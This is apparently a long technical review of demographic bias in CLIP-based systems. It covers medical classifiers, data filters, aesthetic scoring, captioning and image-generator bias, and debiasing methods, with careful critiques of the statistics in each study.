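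Fine-tuning doesn't always help the groups with the most errors, even when it is meant to. All the fine-tuned gender classifiers in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* did worst on children under ten. The version trained to even out results across age and race did no better on these children than the versions that ignored age, and sometimes did worse.

### Eye scans and chest X-rays

In medicine, the group on which a classifier does worst may be patients whose disease it misses. FairCLIP, a version of CLIP for detecting glaucoma, is a well-known attempt to prevent this. According to *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025), the data are 10,000 scans of the back of the eye with clinical notes, with 7,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for testing. FairCLIP continues CLIP's training on these scans and notes and, according to *FairEnc*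 (2026), also reduces the distance between the embeddings of each patient group and those of the whole batch.

*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* tested Qwen, a chat model that accepts images, on the same scans without such a correction. With no examples to learn from, Qwen was 64.9% accurate overall, and the gap between the best and worst group was 5.1 percentage points for gender, 11.3 for race and 13.2 for ethnicity. Some of this may be chance. If the smallest group had 80 patients, its accuracy would have a standard error of about five points, and subtracting the worst group from the best tends to exaggerate differences. Qwen also isn't CLIP, so the figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

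*AdFair-CLIP* (2025) compared CLIP models for chest X-rays before and after further training, and found differences by race and gender in every setting. Its "few-shot" models learned from 10% of a large X-ray collection, far more than a handful of examples per disease. Further training made all the methods less fair. FairCLIP, for example, was on average 33.8% better than ordinary CLIP on five measures of racial fairness when neither had labelled examples. Its advantage fell to 14.1% after the models had moved from one hospital collection to another, so the final classifier kept only part of the pre-trained model's improvement.

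A classifier can also be as accurate as specialists overall but less consistent across groups of patients. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) compared a vision-language model with board-certified radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. The model detected disease about as accurately as the radiologists, but for all three conditions tested, its rate of missed disease varied more than theirs between groups defined by sex, age and race. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are too small to come from 666 independent patients. They probably come from comparing many resampled versions of the same data, so they don't show that the differences are large or would appear in other hospitals.

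### Who passes CLIP's data filter

Filters built on CLIP determine which pictures other systems receive. Their errors are harder to notice than a wrong label because rejected pictures don't appear.

DataComp's filter keeps the 30% of web pictures that best match their captions, which for ViT-L/14 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.243. A zero-shot classifier compares a picture's similarity to several labels, but this filter depends on the absolute similarity between a picture and its own caption. If CLIP matches one group's pictures to their captions slightly less well, the filter removes a larger share of that group's pictures.

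*Multimodal datasets* (2021) warned that a filter built on CLIP could pass CLIP's offensive associations on to later models. *Who's in and who's out?* measured what such a filter kept from 12.8 million image-text pairs in DataComp's unfiltered collection. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software had labelled 42% more as male than as female. The filter kept male faces 3.8 percentage points more often than female ones, which widened that gap to 64%. These figures imply that it kept about 29% of the male faces and 25% of the female ones.

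Girls and young women passed the filter more often than boys and young men, but older women passed less often than older men. In each case, the filter favoured the group that already had more pictures. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification".

The order by race was less expected. The researchers grouped faces by how close CLIP placed them to portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The filter removed Asian faces most often, then White, Latino and Black faces. It kept 35% of the faces closest to Black men and 29% of those closest to Black women. White faces made up two thirds of the pictures, so exclusion amplification doesn't explain why the filter removed them more often than Latino and Black faces.

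Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. This may be because photographs seldom show sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it matches the picture less closely. The words "technology" and "career" passed more often in captions about men, and "queen" and "girl" in captions about women.

Language made a larger difference. English captions were about 36% of the total, and the filter kept 48% of them. Since it kept 30% overall, it must have kept only about 20% of the captions in other languages. This is partly to be expected from a model trained on English, but a dataset filtered this way underrepresents the places where people write in other languages. Websites from non-Western countries also passed the filter less often.

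The audit doesn't establish that CLIP would score two otherwise identical image-text pairs differently because of the person shown. Some groups may pass the filter more often because they appear more often on websites with careful captions. Either way, a model trained on the filtered data has no examples from the pairs that were removed, including the people shown in them.

### The LAION aesthetic score

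LAION's aesthetic predictor is close to a linear probe, but it is trained on ratings instead of class labels. It uses CLIP's image embedding, without the caption, to estimate how highly people would rate a picture on a scale up to ten. The developers of Stable Diffusion used it to select training pictures for early versions, and researchers also use it to judge the output of image generators.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5. About 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality. The team calculated whether each word on a list of identity words appeared in the captions of these top pictures more often than chance would predict.

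Words for women were the most overrepresented, while words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were underrepresented. Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. Of the top pictures, 15,706 had a caption with "woman" or "women", 102 had "gay", nine had "transgender" and none had "non-binary".

The aesthetic score rates pictures of women higher, whereas the data filter removed female faces more often than male ones. Early Stable Diffusion's training data went through both kinds of selection. The two effects don't simply cancel, because they can affect different pictures. A filter that discards older women and a score that rates attractive portraits higher could together leave many women in the data but little variety among them. Taylor and colleagues compare the score's biases to the male gaze in Western art, which presents women mainly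 as something to look at.

They also scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas or the 13,054 works of Islamic art reached 6.5, while 35 of 2,289 European paintings did. But none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman works reached 6.5 either, and 60 Asian works did, many of them Japanese. A preference for realistic, flat pictures over objects and abstract art explains part of this pattern. In a second collection, none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

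This preference probably comes from the ratings, most of which came from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, who rated mainly photographs. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor measures photorealism more than beauty. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of this predictor and three other scorers, calls that conclusion the closest to its own. CLIP's embeddings contain enough information to predict many different tastes, and the choice of raters determined which one the score reproduces.

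### Unsafe-image detectors

*A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification* (2024) describes two common detectors of sexual images that use CLIP in different ways. Stable Diffusion's safety checker compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed list of unsafe concepts, and blocks the picture if it is too similar to any of them. LAION's detector is a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings to separate explicit pictures from harmless ones. The safety checker can therefore inherit a bias from CLIP's text encoder, while LAION's detector can learn one from its training examples.

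LAION's detector tended to confuse bikini pictures with explicit ones. According to the paper, some cultures regard bikinis as explicit, so whether this is an error depends on whose standard the detector should follow. Either way, the blocked bikini pictures would mostly show women.

A strict threshold magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose a detector blocks pictures with a similarity above 0.20 to an unsafe concept. Suppose also that harmless pictures have an average similarity of 0.15 if they show men and 0.16 if they show women, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The detector would then block 0.6% of the harmless pictures of men and 2.3% of those of women, almost four times the rate. These numbers are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible because researchers have found that CLIP models associate women with sexual objectification.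 To measure it, a developer would need to count false alarms separately for each group on comparable harmless pictures, including some of people in swimwear and sports clothes.

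## Image captions and answers from models with a CLIP encoder

When a system uses CLIP to caption a photograph or answer a question about it, a language model writes the text. A biased description can therefore come from CLIP, from the language model, or from the examples used to train the connector, the small network that links CLIP to the language model.

### From a picture to a sentence

LLaVA, a 2023 chat model whose design many others copied, uses CLIP's image encoder to produce one embedding for each patch of the picture. A connector, often with only two layers, converts these embeddings into input for the language model, which produces the answer one word at a time.

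At every word, the language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the picture and on the words so far. If v stands for the converted embeddings, the probability of a whole caption is

P(w₁, …, wₙ | v) = P(w₁ | v) × P(w₂ | v, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | v, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose such a system calls a female surgeon in hospital scrubs a nurse. Any of its three parts could produce this same caption. The encoder may have placed her picture close to pictures of nurses. The connector may have learned to convert pictures of women in scrubs into something close to "nurse" because its training captions used that word. Or the language model may have learned from text that women in hospitals are usually nurses.

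The language model's bias matters most when the picture is unclear. Suppose someone asks who is repairing a car, and the language model, from text alone, rates "a man" five times as likely as "a woman". A blurred picture of a woman makes "a woman" twice as likely as "a man". If the system simply multiplies the two sets of odds, it favours "a man" by 2.5 to 1. A sharp picture that favours "a woman" by 50 to 1 would reverse the answer.

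### Early work on skin tone

Research on biased captions began before captioning systems used CLIP. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, studied COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. They paid workers to judge the gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in the pictures.

The human-written captions in COCO mentioned race for about 0.03% of people who appeared White and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, or 18 times as often. COCO isn't CLIP's training data, but the same habit of leaving out race when describing White people may explain why the label "White" fits White faces so poorly.

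To see whether people describe similar scenes differently, Zhao and colleagues matched pictures of darker-skinned people with pictures of lighter-skinned people in similar surroundings. They kept the closest 40% of the pairs, a total of 876 pictures. An image classifier could not tell the two groups apart when the people were masked out. The researchers then trained classifiers to guess the person's skin tone from the caption alone. The table shows their AUC, where 50 is chance.

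| Captions | From the meaning of the sentence | From the words used |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Six captioning systems | 52.2 to 56.3 | 62.8 to 68.0 |

The systems' captions retained the difference in vocabulary but little of the difference in meaning. For example, one system used "road" more often for darker-skinned people and "street" more often for lighter-skinned people in similar-looking pictures. The paper warns that more advanced systems seem more likely to choose different words for different groups. However, the test set had only 176 pictures, and the margins of error for the older and newer systems overlap.

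### Scoring the bias in a caption

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, turned the same idea into a score called LIC, short for Leakage for Image Captioning. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Replace words such as "woman" and "he" in the captions with a neutral placeholder.
2. Train a classifier to guess the gender of the person in the photograph from the rest of the caption.
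3. Give each caption the classifier's confidence if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong, and take the average.
4. Do the same for human captions of the same photographs, and subtract their average.

A caption about someone in a white dress holding an umbrella scores high because the classifier confidently guesses that the person is a woman. The caption may well be accurate, since she could be wearing a white dress. LIC is above zero when gender is easier to guess from a system's captions than from captions written by people.

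All nine captioning systems tested had positive LIC scores, from 3.7 to 11.8 for gender and from 4.5 to 8.6 for skin tone. The highest gender score belonged to a system with Equalizer, a correction meant to reduce bias by making the system base gender words on the person in the image. Equalizer cut the rate of wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7%, but the rest of the caption became more stereotyped, and the gender LIC score rose from 7.2 to 11.8.

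The absolute scores should be interpreted with care because they depend partly on the classifier's confidence. Hirota and colleagues give 25 as the score of unbiased captions, which assumes that the classifier is right half the time with 50% confidence. A classifier that guesses at random with 90% confidence would score 45, about the same as the systems in the study. Subtracting the score for human captions removes the effect of overconfidence only if the classifier is equally overconfident on both sets of captions. The difference also depends on the network that processes the sentences. The lowest-scoring system had 3.7 with one network and −0.8 with another, although the same systems stayed at the bottom and top of the ranking.

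Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, object that LIC also can't tell the direction of a bias. A system might mention a knife because it saw a woman, or guess "woman" because it saw a knife. Their alternative, DBAC, scores the two directions separately. If M is the bias in the machine captions and H the bias in the human ones, then

DBAC = (M − H) / (M + H)

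The DBAC score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the machine captions are more biased. When the researchers covered the people in the photographs, a captioning system called BLIP had to guess gender from the surrounding objects. DBAC for bias from objects to gender rose from 0.10 to 0.33, while another score, LIC, fell from 11.3 to 0.1. LIC can't detect these guesses because it hides the gender words before scoring a caption.

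Nair and colleagues tested 13 systems, including LLaVA, which has a CLIP encoder. Eight relied more on objects to choose gender words than human captioners did. LLaVA relied on them slightly less (−0.07), and its score for using gender to choose which objects to name was far below the human one (−0.76). The second figure may understate LLaVA's bias, because the formula multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how often the captions name the objects. A system that names fewer of COCO's objects gets a lower score even if it treats men and women exactly as people do. Still, a CLIP encoder evidently doesn't guarantee captions with more gender bias than human ones.

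### Ten CLIP models with the same language model

To find out whether a more biased CLIP model leads to more biased captions, researchers need to vary the CLIP model and keep everything else the same. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues did this in *From Global to Local* (2025), using a published suite of 29 OpenCLIP models that differ in architecture, dataset size and length of training.

They measured bias in the CLIP models in two ways. One was MaxSkew in searches of FairFace. The other was the difference in how often a model found the right caption for pictures of each group among its top five results. To turn those success rates into one number, they divided each group's rate by the sum of all the rates, which gives shares p₁ to pₙ, and calculated

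d = p₁ ln(n p₁) + p₂ ln(n p₂) + … + pₙ ln(n pₙ)

where n is the number of groups. The result is zero when every group has the same rate. Rates of 60% for men and 50% for women give a d of about 0.004, and so do rates of 50% for men and 60% for women, because the measure ignores direction.

A model's measured bias depended heavily on the test pictures. The researchers sorted one collection into five groups of similar pictures, such as sports scenes and people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest on the guitar pictures. For gender and skin tone bias, only the models' ranking on watermarked pictures was significantly related to their overall ranking.

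The researchers then selected ten CLIP models with accuracy between 60% and 65% but different amounts of bias. They joined each to Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. They kept CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only the connector between them, first on 558,000 captioned pictures and then on questions and instructions. Every system had the same training data and settings.

The finished systems were tested on COCO pictures of people, grouped by gender and skin tone. Two of the four measures compared how well the systems captioned pictures of different groups and answered questions about them. The other two, LIC and a similar measure for answers, tested whether the text revealed the person's group. Combining the measures and the groups gave 28 rank correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system.

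None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and most were weak. The highest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias downstream. The direction of the bias didn't carry over reliably either. A CLIP model that did better on lighter-skinned people could lead to a system that did better on darker-skinned people.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the frozen language model explains this. Each connector has to convert its encoder's output into the same format, so with enough training the ten sets of converted embeddings should become alike. To check, they calculated the similarity between every pair of pictures in each model and compared the resulting lists across models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterward, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003. They conclude that bias in the original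 CLIP model is "largely irrelevant" to bias in the finished system.

### Why the missing correlation doesn't rule out transfer

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study this size would detect it only about 30% of the time. The observed 0.61 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.9.

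Running 28 tests makes up for some of this. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every test, about eight should have been significant, so finding none is evidence against consistently strong transfer. But the tests share the same ten models and many of the same scores, so they provide much less evidence than 28 separate studies would. Unreliable measurements would also make any true correlation look weaker, and the result for guitar pictures suggests that bias scores from one set of pictures do not reliably predict those from another.

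A correlation across models also can't detect a bias that all the models share. Suppose each of the ten CLIP models makes "nurse" twice as likely for women as for men, and every finished system inherits this bias. Transfer would be complete, but the correlation couldn't show it because the models wouldn't differ in this bias. This is plausible because all the models in the suite learned from LAION's captions. Convergence wouldn't remove a shared bias either, since ten systems can converge on the same biased answers.

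The evidence for convergence is weaker than the figures suggest. Ramos and colleagues appear to have compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little compared with their average. If the similarities between pictures average 0.5 in two models, with a standard deviation of 0.125, the lists score 0.94 even if they are otherwise unrelated. If training the connectors crowds all the embeddings together, raising the average to 0.8 and lowering the standard deviation to 0.06, the score rises to 0.994. These numbers are invented, but they show that crowding alone could produce the reported rise. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them would show whether the lists still converge once this effect is removed.

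Stereotypes were also unlikely to change the answers in these tasks, because most COCO captions and questions are about things that anyone can see in the picture. A question about who looks trustworthy might have given a different result.

Ghate and colleagues' average correlation of 0.83 can be consistent with these findings because it compares items within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared whole models. An encoder could pass on its ranking of faces perfectly while the finished system's overall bias depended on something else. Search also uses CLIP's embeddings unchanged, whereas a connector transforms them. In that respect, the result for captions is closer to that of Steed and colleagues, who found that the fine-tuning examples mattered more than the pre-trained language model.

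Developers probably can't rely on picking the CLIP model with the lowest published bias score to get fairer captions, at least among models of similar accuracy. The encoder may still contribute bias.

### Changing only the person in the picture

When captions of two photographs differ, the cause could be the person or the surroundings. A counterfactual test avoids this ambiguity by comparing captions for versions of one picture that differ only in the person's apparent race or gender.

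Howard and Fraser (2024) report a large study of this kind, using open-ended text from the models, in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models with Counterfactuals*. Each set of pictures varied the race, gender or body type of the same subject, such as a doctor, while the prompt stayed the same. The person's appearance significantly affected how toxic the text was and how many words about competence it contained. A follow-up, *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024), added prompts that required answers in a fixed format. Both studies used synthetic pictures, and the image generator could introduce other differences between the groups, such as a more expensive-looking coat.

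In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image-editing model to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five racial groups and two genders. The clothes, pose and background stayed the same, apart from small accidental changes.

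In one test, researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked who appeared to earn more, who appeared better educated, or whom the user would feel safer approaching. They asked every question twice with the order reversed and discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, about 19% of the total. The models tended to choose men for income and women for safety. Black women often lost the income comparisons, and White men often won them.

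Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always chose the same group in 79% of the pairings on income, compared with 3% of those on safety. But a forced choice shows how consistent a preference is and little about its size, because a tiny preference can decide every comparison when two pictures are otherwise identical. A tiny gap in similarity can decide a zero-shot label in much the same way.

Salary recommendations give a better idea of how large the bias is. The researchers paired each portrait with short biographies and asked the models for a salary in dollars. Changing only the face could change the salary. The differences were largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much less for people who weren't White. For other occupations, the racial gaps shrank or reversed.

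Lee and colleagues distinguish allocational harm, such as a lower salary, which affects who receives money or opportunities, from representational harm, such as an unflattering caption. A model could produce neutral captions for everyone and still recommend unequal pay, so testing captions alone would miss this.

Studies that use ordinary photographs may partly measure differences in surroundings and clothing, such as who wears a suit. When Gemini estimated salaries from ordinary photographs in an older benchmark, its answers for women and for men each differed from the overall pattern about twice as much as with the edited photographs. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different pictures, and for education levels some racial differences were larger with the edited photographs.

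These results are not specific to CLIP. Chen and colleagues tested finished products such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose makers have not published full details of their image encoders. Many newer open models use SigLIP instead of CLIP, and a few have no separate encoder. The tests show that models of this general kind treat people differently because of their faces, but they do not show which part of the model is responsible.

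### Separating the encoder from the language model

To help locate the bias, Hirota and colleagues masked parts of the COCO photographs and recalculated the gender score for two of their captioning systems, neither of which used CLIP. The table shows the score before they subtracted the human captions' score.

| What they masked | SAT, an older system | OSCAR, a newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 48.5 |
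| The object most associated with one gender | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| The person | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both | 37.2 | 39.0 |

With the person and the object masked, the scores were still well above 25. The researchers concluded that the language model produces a large part of the bias, but this doesn't quite follow, because a caption can reveal the gender of the person in a photograph only if something in the photograph does. If a language model with no useful picture described everyone as a man with a briefcase, the classifier could do no better than chance. The remaining score must come from clues that the masks didn't cover, such as a baseball field, or from an overconfident classifier. The language model may well turn a weak clue into a stereotyped detail, but this experiment can't show how much of the score comes from that.

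In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 30 million synthetic images, each showing two people side by side, with questions such as whom to hire as a cook. They asked Llama 3.2 the questions with and without the images. With the images, it chose people described as British, Scottish, European or Hispanic more often. Without them, it chose people described as Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese or Pakistani more often.

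Raj and colleagues attribute this difference to the image encoder. The images changed the answers, but the connector and the language model process the images too, so the change could have arisen in any of the three. Adding an image also makes the task harder, because the model has to work out which of two people is meant to be Scottish and which Thai. The models made more factual errors about some groups than others, which could change how often each group was chosen even if the models had no hiring preference. An image generator also determined what the Scottish and Thai people looked like.

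Their other results suggest that the biases don't have a single source. The models often chose people for jobs from groups that they described in negative terms. For example, they heavily stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but frequently selected them. If an encoder simply placed some groups closer to unpleasant ideas, we would expect the models to choose those groups less often.

Looking inside the models has not settled the question either. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a photograph showed a man with a given occupation, and whether it showed a woman with that occupation. They recorded the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, for both versions of the question. They then partly replaced one layer's activations with those from the other version and measured how much the answer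 changed. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one dataset, and the image layers for about 34%.

The second figure is puzzling because the experiment changed only the question, and LLaVA's image encoder receives only the photograph. Its activations should be the same for both questions, so exchanging them should change nothing. The first language layer also had a figure of 33%, which suggests that about a third of the effect comes from the way the study measured it. In any case, when a test swaps a word in the question, the effect will tend to appear in the part of the model that processes words, so researchers have to change the pictures to learn how a model treats the men and women in them.

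*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that the image encoder contributes much more to gender bias than the text encoder. But it studied object detection models, which don't write free text. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) proposes reducing the bias in one encoder at a time, with the rest of the model frozen, and attributing the bias to whichever encoder gives the larger improvement. This works only if the correction is equally effective on both encoders. If it works better on text, the text encoder will look like the main source.

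A more convincing experiment would combine several encoders with several language models, train all the combinations on the same data, and show them the same edited photographs. If models with the same encoder showed the same bias whichever language model they used, the encoder would be the likely source. Ramos and colleagues varied only the encoder. Yang and colleagues combined encoders with several language models to rank the encoders, but they compared only accuracy.

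### CLIP's text encoder in image generators

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder rather than its image encoder. It converts the prompt into embeddings, which steer the generator as it turns random noise into a picture. If the embedding of "a nurse" lies close to those of words for women, the generator may draw a woman although the prompt mentions no gender. However, the part that draws the picture also learned from captioned images and could have picked up the same association without CLIP. The gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures closely matches LAION's captions, but this doesn't show which part of the system the association came from. Researchers could test this by training the same generator on the same pictures with different text encoders. Results for early versions of Stable Diffusion might still not apply to many later generators, which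 supplement or replace CLIP's text encoder with a general language encoder such as T5.

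## What changes downstream when CLIP is debiased

To test whether biased embeddings cause biased outputs, researchers can change the bias inside CLIP, keep the task and images the same, and see whether the outputs change. This is a more direct test than correlating the two, which can't show causation. Studies that debias CLIP make this change, although most aim to build a fairer model rather than to find causes.

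Debiasing CLIP can also remove useful information. If a correction scrambled the embeddings completely, a search for "doctor" would return random faces. The skew towards men would disappear, but so would the ability to find doctors. A drop in bias therefore means little without a measure of ordinary accuracy.

### Removing a gender direction

The simplest correction, projection, treats gender as a direction in the embedding space and removes whatever part of a text embedding lies along it. If g is an arrow of length 1 pointing from "woman" to "man", the corrected embedding is

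z′ = z − (z · g) g

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the first for medical content and the second for gender, with positive values for men. The text "a photo of a doctor" is (0.96, 0.28), so it leans male. A photograph of a male doctor is (0.8, 0.6) and one of a female doctor is (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarities to the text are 0.94 and 0.60, so a search ranks the man first. Removing the component along the gender direction g = (0, 1) changes the text embedding to (0.96, 0), which has a similarity of 0.80 to both photographs.

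The difficulty is finding g. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, brought projection from word embeddings to CLIP. They described the unwanted attribute in prompts such as "a photo of a male", put the prompts' embeddings into the columns of a matrix A, and multiplied each text embedding by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This removes everything that lies along any of the prompts. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, object that such prompts can also contain content worth keeping. In the example, let "a male doctor" be (0.6, 0.8) and "a female doctor" (0.6, −0.8). Removing both leaves (0, 0), with no medical content at all. Their difference, (0, 1.6), points along gender alone, so removing only the difference keeps the rest.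 Lian and colleagues use differences of this kind and also leave some of the gender component in place, to limit how far the embedding moves from the original.

Chuang and colleagues had a different remedy, which they call calibration. They look for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ but also gives nearly the same result for pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor":

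minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

Here S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair, and λ sets how much weight the pairs get. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Text embeddings | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Hair colour, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.6 (77.3) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| Plain projection | 48.1 (83.6) | 71.1 (87.0) |
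| Calibrated projection | 74.0 (78.7) | 76.1 (86.2) |

On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, calibration raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 68.8%. Its gain on hair colour was small, and average accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. Zhang and Ré had measured a worst-group accuracy of only 25.7% on Waterbirds for the same uncorrected model. The most likely explanation seems to be that the two teams worded their labels differently. If so, the wording affected worst-group accuracy nearly as much as calibration did.

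The effect on searches also varied. Chuang and colleagues measured it on FairFace using MaxSkew, which is how far the most overrepresented group exceeds an equal share. Calibration halved the gender skew of ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, but hardly changed that of the larger ViT-L/14, which went from 0.206 to 0.200. For race, the larger model improved more, from 0.768 to 0.461.

They also tried the correction on Stable Diffusion, changing only the prompt's embedding. They fitted the matrix to 80 professions and asked people to label the pictures generated for 20 others. The average gender split within a profession moved from about 83:17 to about 76:24. The prompt's embedding therefore influences who appears in the picture, but the original imbalance didn't necessarily come from the text encoder, because changing the embedding could also offset a bias in the image generator.

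### Learned tokens and an adversary

A developer can also train a correction rather than calculate a direction. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) kept both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained two extra tokens, lists of numbers that go in front of every query as if they were words. A small network, called the adversary, takes the similarity scores between a photo of a face and queries such as "a photo of a criminal person", and predicts the person's gender from them. Training adjusts the tokens to make these predictions less accurate.

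The adversary would also fail if CLIP gave every face the same similarity to every query. To prevent this, Berg and colleagues trained the tokens on ordinary captioned pictures at the same time. The table shows gender skew in FairFace searches and how often the right picture was in the top five results for a caption.

| What the tokens learned from | Gender skew | Right picture in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
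| No tokens | 0.233 | 85.9 |
| Adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2 |
| Captions only | 0.247 | 90.6 |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5 |

With two groups, a skew of 0.233 means that 63% of the faces in the results are of one gender, and a skew of 0.113 means that 56% are. Debiasing lowered retrieval by about two points, from 90.6% with tokens trained on captions alone to 88.5% with tokens trained both on captions and to reduce bias. Both figures are higher than the initial 85.9%, but the training captions came from the same source as the test. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 1%.

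### Correcting images and text together

Both methods change only the text side. Zhang and colleagues found different biases in CLIP's two encoders, and they argue that correcting only one side misaligns it with the other, which makes CLIP worse at matching images with text. They add a small module after both encoders that estimates the biased part of each embedding and subtracts it. One part of the training makes the module's bias estimates for images and texts more similar. Another swaps the group in a caption, for example from "a male dancer" to "a female dancer", and trains the module to give both captions the same corrected embedding.

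The baselines were calibrated projection and CLIP-clip, an older method that deletes the embedding dimensions most closely related to gender. FACET contains full-body photographs, whereas FairFace shows only faces. The results are for ViT-B/16.

| Correction | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, FACET | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.478 | 68.0 |
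| Calibrated projection | 0.161 | 0.460 | 65.1 |
| Joint correction | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.1 |

The joint correction removed almost two thirds of the skew on faces and lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point, but it removed only 7% of the skew on full-body photographs. The module was trained on cropped faces, so it may not detect gender cues in clothes and surroundings. Some of the remaining skew could also come from the dataset, if FACET contains more men than women and the score uses equal shares as its baseline.

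### Correcting single attention heads

Most CLIP models encode images with a vision transformer, in which each layer contains several attention heads that gather information from different parts of the image. The final image embedding is approximately the sum of what the heads and the other parts of each layer contribute, so a developer can change one head's contribution and leave the others alone.

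Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, used this to look for the heads responsible for a bias. For Waterbirds, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Take the pictures in which the background is misleading, such as a waterbird on land.
2. For each picture, find the head that does most to favour the correct class over the wrong one.
3. Compare the pictures that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. Heads that stand out in the wrong ones probably carry the background, and heads that stand out in the right ones probably carry the bird.
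4. Replace the output of the background heads with its average over all pictures, and strengthen the bird heads using descriptions written by GPT-4o.

With an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 74.6% and average accuracy from 72.3% to 84.1%. On a harder test with 45 kinds of animal, average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model, but calibrated projection lowered it in all three models. On Waterbirds, projection also lowered worst-group accuracy with the largest model, ViT-H/14, from 50.3% to 18.1%.

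Yeo and colleagues then tested for gender bias across occupations, using generated pictures of men and women at work. Debiasing reduced the average gap between CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy for men and for women from 16.3 to 9.4 points. In the ten occupations with the largest gaps, it fell from 74 points to 10, though selecting those ten makes the starting figure unusually high.

This is some of the best evidence that a bias inside CLIP causes errors in its labels, because the task stayed the same and most of the encoder was untouched. On Waterbirds, applying the same changes to randomly chosen heads worked poorly, so the improvement depends on which heads are changed. The method needs examples with known groups to find those heads. With groups predicted by CLIP instead, the worst-group figure for ViT-B/16 fell from 73.3% to 61.8%.

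### Which encoder to correct

*Freeze and Reveal* tested which encoder contributes more to a gender gap by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on celebrity pictures that went against gender stereotypes. It changed only the text encoder, only the image encoder, or both. CLIP then classified the gender of people shown in their occupations, either alone or with a second person. The table shows the difference between its accuracy for men and for women, in percentage points.

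| Part of CLIP changed | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 30 |
| Text encoder | 5 | 17 |
| Image encoder | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

The study concludes that CLIP's image encoder is the more biased one, but the training may not have corrected both encoders equally well. The celebrity pictures counted as stereotypical or not based on traits like beards, glasses and smiles, which have little to do with occupations. The training may simply have made the image encoder better at recognising men, since its accuracy on them in the two-person test rose from 41% to 54%. A second way of choosing the training pictures gave much weaker results in that test, with a gap of 29 points after changing the image encoder and 37 after changing the text encoder, which is worse than with no correction.

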